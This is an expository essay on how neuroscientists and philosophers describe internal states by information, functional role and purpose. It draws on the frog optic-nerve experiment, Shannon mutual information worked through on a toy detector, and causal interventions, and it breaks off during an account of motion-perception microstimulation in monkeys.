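# Describing internal states by information, functional role and purpose, with and without the word "representation"

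## What it means to say that an internal state represents something

In neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The belief that today is Tuesday is a representation, and on the usual view so is the pattern of activity in a driver's visual system when a cyclist comes into sight. Psychologists use such states to explain many things, from the path of a reaching arm to the parsing of a sentence, and neuroscientists look for them in single cells and whole brain regions. Yet there is no agreed account of what makes a state a representation or what determines what it is about. Shea (2018) calls this gap "a little problem in the foundations" in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a philosophy book that tries to give such an account.

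People who say that a brain state represents something usually mean one or more of three things: the state carries information about what it represents, it helps produce behaviour, or it serves a purpose. A researcher can establish one of these without the others, and can report any of them without using the word "representation".

### Content and error

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses the neutral term "internal state" for any measured condition of a system, whether or not it turns out to be a representation. Its typical examples are the activity of a small volume of brain tissue in a scanner and the activation of units in the middle layers of an artificial neural network. When philosophers take a state to represent something, they call the state a vehicle and use "content" for what it represents.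 Shea's example is a thought about how much pasta to cook, whose content is that each person needs 150 grams.

A representation with a content of this kind has accuracy conditions, which are the ways the world would have to be for the representation to be correct. A street map of a city is accurate if the streets run as drawn. If the map puts the railway station on the wrong bank of the river, it misrepresents the city, because the world does not meet the map's accuracy conditions. It is still a map of that city, not a correct map of some other town whose station happens to be on that side. A map can be wrong only because what it is about stays the same whether or not it is accurate.

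Smoke carries information about fire, but unlike a map, it cannot be wrong. A hiker who sees smoke above a ridge learns that there is probably a fire behind it. If the smoke turns out to come from a theatre company's smoke machine, the hiker was wrong about the fire, but the smoke was not. Reliability does not explain this difference, because smoke may be a far better guide to fire than an old map is to a city.

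Brain states look more like maps than like smoke, because people and animals make mistakes that seem to start inside them. Baker, Lange and colleagues compare someone with normal sight to someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first, the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. A natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. But the wearer's internal states depend on the scene just as strictly as the other person's do, and contain as much information about it. So if one of the two visual systems is in error, it must be failing to meet some standard that these statistical relations do not determine.

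People set the standard for a map's accuracy, because someone drew it as a map of the city and others rely on it as one. No one sets such a standard for the states of a visual system. Shea points out that words probably get their meaning from what speakers take them to mean, but that mental states in general can't get theirs this way, because interpreting them would require further mental states, which would need interpreting in turn, and so on without end. Some states must therefore have content that does not come from an interpreter. Much of the philosophical work on representation tries to say what in the system or its history could give a brain state its content.

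Some representations, such as goals, plans and daydreams, are not meant to match the present world. It would be odd to call a goal inaccurate because nobody has reached it yet. The examples here are all simpler states that represent how things are.

### Correlation, causal role and teleology

The standard three-part division comes from *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*). The first aspect is correlation, meaning that a neural representation correlates with the thing it represents. The second is causal role, meaning that the representation has a characteristic effect on behaviour. The third is teleology, meaning that the behaviour serves some goal and the representation therefore does too. Kording explained the motive to Perkins in *Defining Neural "Representation"*, a University of Pennsylvania news story, saying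 that the word "representation" "might mean something very different from one professor to another".

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) gave a longer list in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, the first draft of the article. It had four criteria, and they held that a claim to have found a representation should meet them all. Three of these match the later aspects, with "correspondence" in place of correlation. The fourth was exclusivity, which requires a representation to be the only state that makes its particular contribution to behaviour. Baker and colleagues argue that if two groups of neurons run in parallel and either alone is enough to drive the behaviour, nobody can make a good case that each of them is *the* representation. A further reason they give is that a state that varies with some feature of the world, and whose removal stops the animal from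 dealing with that feature, might still be only one part of a larger representation, or a relay that represents nothing. To rule this out, a researcher has to describe the mechanism and say what the state's correspondence with the feature does in it.

That second reason seems better than the first. An aircraft may carry two altimeters, either of which is enough to fly by, and it would be strange to conclude that neither measures altitude. Exclusivity remains only as a request for detail about the causal role. The published article has no separate heading for exclusivity, though the word "characteristic" in its description of causal role may be left over from it.

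An internal state can be described by its information, functional role or purpose. Information is statistical dependence between the state and something else, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Functional role is what currently causes the state and what the state causes in the rest of the system and in behaviour. Purpose is what the state is for, which philosophers usually explain by the past effects for which evolution selected it or learning kept it. The word "function" is ambiguous because it can mean either functional role or purpose. A heart's current effects include pumping blood and making a thumping sound that is useful to doctors, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

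Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence under four headings. A brain response is sensitive to a feature if it is informative about it, specific if little besides that feature changes the response, invariant if other features make no difference when that feature is held fixed, and functional if the brain uses the information downstream. The first three headings concern information, the fourth concerns functional role, and none covers purpose. Baker, Lange and colleagues also have four criteria: whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could use, and whether they do use it. Goals enter this scheme as a way of judging which information is worth having, but a state could carry useful information without being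 there for that reason. Both schemes make finer distinctions than the three-part division about what experimenters usually measure. The three-part division has the advantage of keeping purpose separate, and in the 2021 draft purpose is the source of the standard that a misrepresentation fails to meet.

### The frog's optic nerve

The most discussed example in this literature is an experiment by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, on what travels along a frog's optic nerve. Most earlier work had tested the retina with small spots of light, assuming that the eye sends the brain something like a copy of the pattern of brightness. Lettvin and colleagues instead showed the frog a wide range of things, including objects it would tend to eat or flee, and looked for what each nerve fibre responded to.

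The experimenters opened a small flap of bone behind the eye or over the brain and recorded from single fibres with a fine metal electrode. The frog lay still on a cork platform under a moist cloth, facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. They stuck objects to small magnets on the inner surface and moved them with a large magnet on the outside.

Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. One group responded to sharp edges, moving or still, another to moving edges only, and a third to dimming of the light. The fourth group, called "net convexity detectors" in the paper, made the experiment famous. Each of these fibres fired when a dark object about three degrees across or less moved through the patch of the visual field that the fibre covered, and it kept firing if the object stopped there. (A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Jerky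 motion worked better than smooth motion. The fibres did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark shape. When an eight-degree square moved into a seven-degree patch, there was a good response if a corner entered first but none if an edge did. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect. Dimming the lighting about three-hundredfold made little difference, but a tenth of a second of complete darkness ended the continuing response to an object that had stopped.

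In one demonstration, the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, about seven inches from the eye, and the fibre did not respond. They got an excellent response when they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but none when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

All this fits with how frogs feed. A frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or a worm if it moves like one, so a dangled bit of meat or any other small moving object can fool it. It will starve among food that does not move. Lettvin and colleagues say they were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers", and ask, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?"

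The same fibres can have four different descriptions, one sentence each:

- When one of these fibres fires, it is more likely than when the fibre is silent that a small dark object is moving in a certain part of the frog's view.
- Small dark moving objects make the fibre fire, and its firing helps to make the frog leap and snap at that place.
- The firing is there to get the frog fed, because frogs have such fibres today as a result of the insects that earlier frogs caught with their help.
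- The firing represents that there is a bug at that place, and is accurate if there is one and inaccurate if there is not.

The evidence for the four sentences is very uneven. The recordings bear directly on the information sentence, since they show which stimuli make the fibre fire and which do not. They establish only the first half of the sentence about functional role. The fibres end in the frog's visual midbrain, the tectum, where the experimenters also recorded from them, so the signal reaches a part of the brain that could direct a leap. But the frogs in the apparatus did not hunt, and nobody stimulated or silenced the convexity detectors to see whether snapping depended on them. The link from firing to feeding is inferred from the match between what excites the fibres and what frogs attack, which is a good inference but still rests on a correlation. As for purpose, Lettvin and colleagues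 simply state that the purpose of a frog's vision is to get it food and let it escape predators. Few would dispute that, but it is a claim about vision as a whole, and they offer no evolutionary evidence about this group of fibres. In their summary, they also limit the interpretation to the frog.

Recordings confirm the first sentence, but no electrode could confirm the last in the same way. "Bug" might be the wrong word in it, and philosophers have long disputed whether the firing is about bugs, food or only small dark moving things. Suppose that someone pulls a black bead past the frog, and the frog snaps at it. The information sentence is still true, because it concerns only what is likely and only small dark objects. The functional role sentence is also true, because the bead made the fibre fire and the firing helped to make the frog snap. The purpose sentence is true too, although this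 time the firing has not done what it is there to do, and the frog gets nothing to eat. This need not be a malfunction, because every part of the frog may have worked as it should. Only the last sentence implies that the firing was *inaccurate*. The hardest question in the subject is whether this inaccuracy is a further fact about the frog, or just another way of saying that the firing was there to get the frog fed and did not.

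### A toy detector

An invented device suits the arithmetic better than the frog, because Lettvin and colleagues did not count how often the frog's fibres fire in a pond with and without an insect nearby. Suppose a target is present on half of all occasions, and the device has one internal state that is either on or off. The state is on in 90% of the occasions when the target is present and in 10% of those when it is absent. Over 1,000 typical occasions, the counts are as follows.

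| | State on | State off |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | 450 | 50 |
| Target absent | 50 | 450 |

An observer who sees only the state can use the table to make a good guess about whether the target is there. The chance that it is there is 50% before the observer looks at the state, 90% if the state is on, and 10% if the state is off.

The table does not show the state's functional role, because the counts would be the same whether the state released a trap or was connected to nothing. It does not show a purpose either. An engineer would call the 50 occasions in the lower left cell false alarms, but that name assumes that the state ought to be on only when the target is present, which the table does not establish. The counts show only that the state and the target usually occur together, as smoke and fire do.

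### Two separate questions

Two questions about such cases are easily confused. The first is whether a scientist can state each of the three descriptions in full without the word "representation" or a disguised equivalent. For the toy detector's information, the answer is clearly yes, because the table does so. The answer is less obvious for purpose, because a detector might be *for* detecting a target only if its state is already about the target. In a 2021 draft, Baker and colleagues advise researchers who cannot meet all four criteria to report their findings in merely correlational or causal terms. This advice assumes that the answer is at least partly yes and that findings stated in such terms are worth having.

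Even if the answer to the first question is yes, we can still ask what the word "representation" adds to the three descriptions. "Widow" is shorter than "woman whose husband has died" but adds no fact to it. "Representation" might likewise be just a shorter way to say that information, functional role and purpose are found together. Or it might add something that none of them contains, a content that can be false, and with it a kind of explanation that would otherwise be missing. Shea takes the second view, arguing that even when neuroscientists can identify the causes of behaviour in purely neural terms, they do not understand why that activity produces this behaviour until they know what in the animal's surroundings the activity is about. Shea acknowledges that others would drop content from the theory and keep only the neural mechanism.

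## Information: what can be learned about the world from a state

The counts for the toy detector show that its state and the target depend on each other. Shannon (1948) developed the standard measure of this dependence in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He was studying telegraph and telephone lines, where the problem is to reproduce at one end a message chosen at the other. Messages often have meaning, but Shannon set this aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer needs to know only which messages are possible and how likely each one is.

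### Mutual information

The theory starts from a measure of uncertainty called entropy, written H. If a variable s can take the values s₁, s₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(s) = −[p(s₁) log₂ p(s₁) + p(s₂) log₂ p(s₂) + …]

where p(s₁) is the probability of the value s₁. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

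I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

Here s is a feature of the world, r is an internal state, and H(s | r) is the average uncertainty about s that remains for an observer who knows r.

The toy detector's target is present half the time, so H(s) is 1 bit. Once an observer knows the state, the chance that the target is present is either 90% or 10%, and in both cases the remaining uncertainty is that of a 10/90 split:

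H(s | r) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The state therefore carries 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, of information about the target.

This may seem low for a state that matches the target nine times in ten. Shannon explains why with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second, which is 1,000 minus the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent, 81 bits a second. Subtracting only the ten wrong digits would give 990. But the same method would give 500 bits a second for a line so noisy that the digits received had nothing to do with those sent, because half of them would still match by luck. The 81 bits are also how much extra information someone who could see both ends would have to supply each second for the receiver to correct the errors. For the toy detector, the correction would take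 0.47 bits per occasion.

If the labels "on" and "off" are swapped, the state is on in 10% of the occasions when the target is present and in 90% of those when it is absent. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits. An observer who knows the new frequencies can guess just as well as before, by expecting the target when the state is off. A state that was off whenever the target was present and on whenever it was absent would carry one bit, as much as a perfect detector. Shannon distinguishes noise, which varies from one signal to the next, from distortion, which always changes a given signal in the same way. The receiver can undo distortion if no two different signals come out the same. Swapping the labels is a distortion of this kind, so it loses no information.

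So mutual information has no notion of error. Shannon calls some received digits wrong only because the engineers have decided that a 1 sent should arrive as a 1, and the formula for mutual information doesn't use that decision.

Mutual information also differs from the ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits the relation between two quantities. Pohl and colleagues describe a neural response that is strong at both ends of a feature's range and weak in the middle. Its correlation with the feature can be zero even though the response is highly informative about it.

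### Certainty, or only a better chance

Mutual information is an average over many occasions, so it gives an amount of information without specifying what anyone could learn on a particular occasion. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, his summary of a 1981 philosophy book, objects that this leaves out information in the everyday sense. One message might be that someone's grandmother has had a stroke, and another that someone's daughter is getting married. We can average the amounts of information they carry but not their contents.

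Dretske therefore defines the content of a single signal. A signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The dependence must also be lawful, so a thermometer carries no information about a distant room that merely happens to be at the same temperature.

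By this definition, the toy detector's state never carries the information that the target is present, and it still wouldn't if the 90% were 99.9%. Dretske gives three reasons for being so strict. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a state could carry the information that a target is present and the information that it is moving, but not the information that both are true, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost in copying even if every link in the chain met the threshold. If a second device copies the toy detector's state correctly 90% of the time, the chance that the target is present when the second device is on is only 82%. Third, someone who knows only that a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones cannot know that a ball drawn from it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that this person has the information that it is red.

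In *Probability and information*, a reply to the book, Suppes accepts the first two results but denies that they are defects. A conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises is less certain than each of them, and some information is lost when it is relayed many times. Suppes adds that no Geiger counter in a real experiment is perfectly efficient. Physicists expect some false alarms and misses, and it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment gave them no information.

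Dretske replies that some possibilities do not count. The spring in a gauge might suddenly weaken, but people who use the gauge take its spring for granted, much as they call a room empty without worrying about the dust in it. This reply deals with broken springs but not with ordinary unreliability. Scarantino points out in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so a ringing bell does not make it certain that there is a visitor. The argument from the bag of balls is the best of the three, but it shows only that *knowledge* requires more than a high probability. That matters to Dretske, who defines knowledge as belief caused by information, but it matters less to someone who wants to describe how an animal gets by on imperfect signs.

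The main alternative is that a signal carries information about an event if it makes the event more likely. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, require that the probability of the event be higher given the signal than without it. The toy detector easily passes, since the probabilities are 90% and 10%. Scarantino later broadens the condition to cover any change in probability, up or down, and measures the change by

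log₂ [p(event given the signal) / p(event beforehand)]

When the toy detector's state is on, its pointwise mutual information is +0.85 bits with the target's presence and −2.32 bits with the target's absence. Averaging the two values, weighted by how often each case occurs, gives the mutual information, 0.53 bits.

The condition is easy to meet. Suppose the target is now present on only 10 occasions in 1,000, while the device still responds as before. It will be on for 9 of those 10 occasions and for 99 of the other 990. When it is on, the chance of a target rises from 1% to about 8%. By Scarantino's measure, that is a gain of 3.06 bits, far more than the earlier 0.85, even though there is probably no target. Scarantino therefore argues that a full account of what a signal carries has to include both how much each probability has changed and its resulting value.

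Two things can also occur together without either making the other more probable. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, illustrates this with the psychologist Robert Rescorla's experiments on rats that heard tones and received electric shocks. How well the rats learned to connect the two depended on whether a tone made a shock more likely. If a shock came with 40% of the tones and never without a tone, they learned the connection as strongly as they could. If a shock came with 20% of the tones and never without one, they learned it almost as well. But if a shock was 20% likely whether or not there was a tone, they hardly learned it at all, although tone and shock coincided as often as in the second condition.

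The accounts differ most over false alarms, such as the 50 occasions when the toy detector's state is on but there is no target. For Dretske, the state never carries the information that a target is present, even when there is one. For Scarantino and Piccinini, it carries the information that a target is *probably* present, which is true even when there is none. Stegmann compares this with two other views. Ruth Millikan holds that a state carries information about a target only when it is connected to one in the usual way, which would exclude false alarms. Shea's 2007 account seems to imply that every occurrence of the state carries the information that a target is present, so in a false alarm that information is false.

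Stegmann objects that Millikan's answer gives up the idea that an imperfect correlation is enough. Stegmann also objects that false information would require a new way to tell information from representation, since the two are usually distinguished by the possibility of error. Scarantino and Piccinini's answer avoids both problems, but it implies that the state carries the same true information on a false alarm as on a hit, so that information is not mistaken even when the alarm is false.

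Baker (2021), in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*, still defends the stricter tradition, arguing that information requires truth and that Dretske's original view is too strict because of how it treats laws. But Baker also holds that this kind of information is not enough to determine the content of a cognitive or biological process. Dretske also adds something to information, using learning to explain how a belief can be false.

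### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Neuroscientists usually want to know how well a response indicates one feature among many. Pohl and colleagues use Shannon's measure to quantify sensitivity, specificity and invariance. In their example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The feature of interest, ripeness, is s, the neural response is r, and any other feature, such as colour, is n.

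Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance all run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature accounts for. A response can be highly sensitive and not very specific, for example if it identifies ripe apples perfectly but also varies with the participant's alertness. Invariance concerns whether n still affects the response among apples of the same ripeness.

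The toy detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.53, because both entropies are 1 bit. When the target is present on only 1% of occasions, the mutual information falls to about 0.025 bits, the sensitivity to 0.31 and the specificity to 0.05. The device itself is unchanged, so these measures depend on the environment as well as the state. Pohl and colleagues warn that a dependence found under the conditions of an experiment may not hold outside it. They also warn against confusing their terms with those used for medical tests, where sensitivity is the proportion of real cases that the test detects and specificity is the proportion of healthy people who test negative. In the medical sense, the toy detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, however rare the target is.

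To illustrate invariance, suppose that half of the toy detector's original 1,000 occasions are in daylight and half are in the dark. The detector makes no mistakes in daylight and is wrong 20% of the time in the dark, so its overall error rate is still 10%. Given the target, the entropy of the state is 0.47 bits. Given both the target and the lighting, it averages 0.36 bits. The difference of 0.11 bits is I(n; r | s), and the invariance to lighting is 0.36 / 0.47, or about 0.77.

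The answers depend on which other features the researcher considers. If the red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones do not, a response to redness will appear sensitive to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend including a variety of apple that can be ripe and green, and also measuring sensitivity to ripeness among apples of the same colour, I(s; r | n) / H(s | n). This measure is zero for a response that depends only on colour. No experiment can hold everything else fixed, so any claim to have found the right feature is provisional. Claims of invariance need particular care when they rest on a failure to find an effect, since a larger sample or a better measurement might reveal one.

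Pohl and colleagues do not expect a sensitivity of 1, partly because representations can be inaccurate. For example, a person who knows little about trees may represent a tree as a beech when it is not one. Low sensitivity shows that the person's internal state is a poor guide to the species, but we can conclude that the person is *wrong* about this tree only if the state already means "beech". A meaningless state that was an equally poor guide because of random noise could have the same sensitivity.

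### Usable format

Signals in a brain pass through many stages, and there is a limit on what the later ones can contain. If r₂ depends on s only through r₁, then

I(s; r₂) ≤ I(s; r₁)

By the data processing inequality, no amount of processing can add information about the source. For example, the toy detector carries 0.53 bits about the target, while the device that copies the detector matches the target 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits.

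The retina's output therefore carries at least as much information about which object is in view as any later visual area that depends on the eye for its signals. Baker and colleagues use this to show that information can be useful without being in a usable format. A cat's front and side views produce very different patterns in the retina, and the front view of a dog may produce a pattern closer to the cat's front view than the cat's side view does. The later stages lose information about the scene but make the object's identity easier to read. According to Pohl and colleagues, sophisticated statistical models can already decode an object's category from early visual areas. Further along, in the inferotemporal cortex, groups of neurons respond very specifically to object category, regardless of details such as the object's orientation.

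Researchers usually use linear decoding to test whether information is easy to read. A linear decoder multiplies the activity of each cell by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to one set of recordings and test them on another. Because a single neuron can do something similar with its inputs, many researchers assume that whatever a linear decoder can extract is available to the next stage of the brain.

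A linear decoder can miss information that a state carries. In an invented example, two cells are each on half the time, independently of each other, and a target is present whenever exactly one of them is on. Each cell alone carries no information about the target, but the two together carry 1 bit, because their states determine whether it is present. A linear decoder reading both cells will be wrong about at least one of the four possible patterns, whatever its weights and threshold. If a third cell is added that fires when exactly one of the other two is on, it carries the same 1 bit about the target as the pair, and less about the two cells' individual states. It adds no information, but it lets a linear decoder read the target from one cell with one threshold.

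Choosing a decoder therefore involves assumptions. Baker and colleagues identify two, that the decoded feature matters to the system and that the system could read information in that format. Requiring the decoder to be linear may be too strict, because single neurons can also perform nonlinear operations. It may also be too generous, because a decoder can draw on every recorded cell at once, whereas real neural connections are usually sparse. Whether a format is usable also depends on the user. A person who recognises objects evidently has a decoder for their own retina, though a very complicated one. Baker and colleagues compare this with an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read.

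The right design for a decoder depends on its purpose. Pohl and colleagues explain that a researcher who only wants to measure information should use a flexible decoder, such as a deep neural network, while taking care that it does not just memorise chance patterns in the data. A researcher who wants to model how the brain itself reads the response will limit the decoder to what a neuron or a layer of neurons could plausibly do. A flexible decoder's success in the retina shows that information about objects is there. A linear decoder's failure is compatible with this, because it shows only that the information is not there in a linear format.

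A decoder's performance sets only a lower limit on the information present. Success on new data shows that some information is there, but failure may mean only that the decoder was unsuitable or that there was too little data. Similarly, if a decoder does better with colour than with shape, the brain area may still carry more information about shape in a form that the decoder cannot use. Baker and colleagues note that a signal may also be too localised or too brief for a brain scanner to pick up. Successful decoding does not show that the brain uses the information, and experiments have found that it does not always do so.

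### What dependence leaves open

States that carry information are everywhere. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited or anxious they are, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Some researchers, especially in machine learning, call any state that carries information a representation, and Baker and colleagues do not think this is a mistake. But in that sense a heart rate represents excitement, so anyone who thinks that brains represent the world in some richer sense needs a further condition.

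Mutual information is also symmetric. I(s; r) equals I(r; s), so the toy detector's state and the target each carry 0.53 bits about the other. If carrying information were enough for representation, causes would represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. Raising probabilities is symmetric too, because if A makes B more likely, B makes A more likely. Dretske's condition is asymmetric, since a signal can guarantee a fact that does not guarantee the signal, but hardly any real signal satisfies the condition.

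A state always carries information about many things at once. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond when a brighter patch lies next to a darker one at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call them edge detectors, but Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell could equally be said to represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small element of a texture. Its activity depends on all three. Dretske accepts that his definition has the same result. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle.

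Choosing the feature about which a state carries the *most* information would favour the nearest cause, so visual states would turn out to be about other parts of the visual system. This follows from the data processing inequality. If an object affects a cell only through the light reaching the eye, the cell must carry at least as much information about the light as about the object, and at least as much about the activity of the cells that feed into it as about the light. Sensitivity can rank a distant feature higher, because it divides the information by the feature's entropy, but the ranking then depends on how finely the researcher divides up the feature. A state might be very sensitive to whether a tree is a conifer and much less sensitive to which kind of conifer it is.

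The most serious gap in describing states by information is the lack of any account of error. Prism glasses that swap left and right show this in a living system, as the swapped labels did in the toy detector. Each scene still produces its own pattern, so a receiver could in principle undo the distortion, and the wearer therefore loses no information.

The wearer's mistaken reaching can be described as misrepresentation or, as Baker and colleagues also suggest, as a kind of *misuse*, in which the information about location is present and usable but the wearer's reaching does not use it properly. Both descriptions fit the same statistics, and no further measurement of information would favour one over the other. Before the wearer put on the glasses, this pattern of activity occurred when an object was on the left, and now it occurs when the object is on the right. This change alone does not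 show that the visual state is now wrong, because nothing in either correlation makes the old one the standard for judging the new. The standard has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from how the rest of the brain responds to the pattern or from what the pattern is for.

Imagination raises a different difficulty, because when a person pictures a house that nobody has built, there is no house for the internal state to depend on. Baker and colleagues conclude that such cases need a conception of representation that does not require a state to carry information about the present world.

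### Questions that need only information

Engineers can use the information in a brain state without deciding whether the state represents anything. The design of a brain-computer interface, which might let a paralysed person control a robotic arm, typically begins with a search for signals from which a decoder can predict the intended movement. Baker and colleagues remark that activity that accompanies an intended movement but drives no muscle could be ideal for this. Engineers do need to know a little about how the brain itself uses its signals, though. Work with rhesus macaques suggests that the patterns suitable for controlling an interface are largely limited to those already well established in the animal's brain, presumably because they already have effects there.

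Information alone is also enough to establish where in a system a signal is available. A typical finding is that a decoder can tell faces from other things using activity in the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, but can identify individual faces more readily from a region further forward. People usually report this as a discovery about what each region represents. It can be restated, without losing anything, as a finding about which decoder succeeds where, which other researchers can check by fitting the same kind of decoder to new data. Similarly, an engineer who wants to reuse part of a trained artificial network for a new task needs to know that it contains the right information in a usable format, but doesn't need to know what the original network did with that information.

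The third use is to find out what limits performance. The information an early stage carries about a feature limits how well anything that depends on that stage alone can perform. For a continuous feature such as the angle of a line, this information is measured by Fisher information, J(s), which is how sensitive the probabilities of the responses are to a small change in the feature. The variance of any unbiased estimate of the feature from those responses must be at least 1/J(s). Pohl and colleagues cite a 1988 study which found that the smallest difference in angle that people can reliably detect matches the smallest that a decoder could detect in a model of responses in the primary visual cortex. This gives a good explanation of why people cannot do better, without requiring a decision about what the responses mean. The match also suggests that people's judgements depend on the cells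 being modelled. But a different group of cells with the same limit would predict the same performance. To tell the two groups apart, an experimenter would have to change the activity of one and see whether the judgements change.

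## Functional role: what a state does in the system

Cells whose activity matches an animal's judgements may or may not influence those judgements. To find out, researchers have to establish the cells' functional role, especially what their activity causes. Any state has many effects, most of no interest. A firing neuron, for example, uses oxygen and slightly warms the tissue around it. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975), a philosophy article on explanation in biology and psychology, gives an influential account of which effects scientists pick out and why.

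### Explaining a capacity by its parts

Cummins begins with something a whole system can do, such as an assembly line's capacity to make a product. The line divides production into tasks, and each worker or machine can do one of them. These abilities, used in the right order, explain how the line can make the product. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is the ability that helps explain this capacity. If the line makes several products, an ability may be essential to one and irrelevant to another.

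On Cummins's definition, a thing has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of a larger system. A heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. The heart must be able to pump, and the analysis must correctly explain the transport partly by that ability. The heart's thumping plays no part in that explanation. Cummins allows that the heart might function as a noise-maker relative to some other analysis, for example if a psychological capacity turned out to depend on regular thumps.

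Cummins's account could make functions too easy to find. He denies that the heart has the function of making a rhythmic noise, although each part of the circulatory system makes a sound that contributes to a characteristic noise, and the heart sets the tempo. An analysis is more interesting if the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, because the organisation of the parts then explains more. Explaining how a brain recognises patterns by components that can do little more than store ones and zeros is therefore more interesting than explaining a large noise by several small ones. Cummins admits that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of case, so talk of functions is appropriate to varying degrees.

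Most earlier philosophers had assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins thinks this is true only of things that someone made or put in place for a reason. What a heart does explains how the body works, but not how it came to have a heart. Cummins's concept is a good definition of functional role because it leaves purpose aside. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, calls these "Cummins functions" and contrasts them with "proper functions", which belong to the description of purpose.

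Some philosophers go further and say that a state's role determines its *meaning*. On this view, often called conceptual role semantics, a person has the concept "and" because of the inferences they draw with it. Describing a functional role does not require accepting this theory. An engineer can say what switches the toy detector's state on, and what the state then sets off, without deciding whether the state means "target", "strike now" or nothing. A functional role also differs from the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, which is central to Frances Egan's account of computational explanation.

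### Setting a state from outside

Researchers may attribute to a part a role it does not have, and they may not be able to detect the mistake from recordings alone. The usual test is an intervention, in which the researcher sets the state from outside and checks whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose the toy detector can now strike at its target, and does so 80% of the time when its state is on and 10% of the time when the state is off. Because the state is on for 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets, the device strikes 73% of the time when a target is present and 17% of the time when there is none. Now add an indicator lamp that comes on whenever the state does. The lamp carries the same 0.53 bits about the target as the state, and it predicts the strikes just as well. But if an experimenter switches the lamp on by hand, nothing else changes.

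| | State | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Chance of a strike when it comes on by itself | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a strike when it stays off by itself | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a strike when forced on | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Chance of a strike when forced off | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The figure of 0.45 is simply how often the device strikes overall. In work on causation, do(r = on) means that someone has set r to "on", as opposed to finding it on. The effect of the state on striking is

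p(strike | do(r = on)) − p(strike | do(r = off)) = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

and the effect of the lamp is zero. Forcing the state also cuts the link between the target and the strikes. Normally the strikes carry about 0.24 bits of information about the target. If an experimenter holds the state on, the device strikes 80% of the time whether or not a target is there, and the strikes carry none.

Pohl and colleagues say a neural response has "functionality" when later processes that rely on information about a feature get it from that response. They argue that use implies causation, so the test is whether changing the response changes the information available to those processes. In their example, a participant chooses whether to eat an apple. Activity might spill over from the area that guides the choice into a second area that has no part in it, and a third area might monitor what the participant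 does. Activity in the second and third areas could be related to the apple's ripeness and to whether the participant eats it, but in neither area would it be functional as a representation of ripeness.

Baker and colleagues point out that a state may act on memory and influence behaviour only later, so if the animal's behaviour does not change in the next few seconds, that does not prove the state does nothing.

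### Changing what a monkey reports

In the middle temporal area (MT), part of the visual cortex, more than 90% of neurons respond more strongly to motion in one direction than in others. Neighbouring neurons tend to respond most strongly to the same direction, so a weak current from an electrode tip can excite a group tuned to similar directions. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) used such currents in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* to try to change what rhesus monkeys reported seeing.

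Each monkey kept its eyes on a central point while a patch of dots appeared to one side. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jumped about at random. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right. The experimenters placed the dots in the part of the visual field that the cells at the electrode responded to, and chose the cells' preferred direction and its opposite as the two directions of motion. On a random half of the trials, they passed a current of 10 microamps through the electrode while the dots were visible. The monkey still got a drink only for reporting the dots' real direction, so the rewards did not teach it to follow the current.

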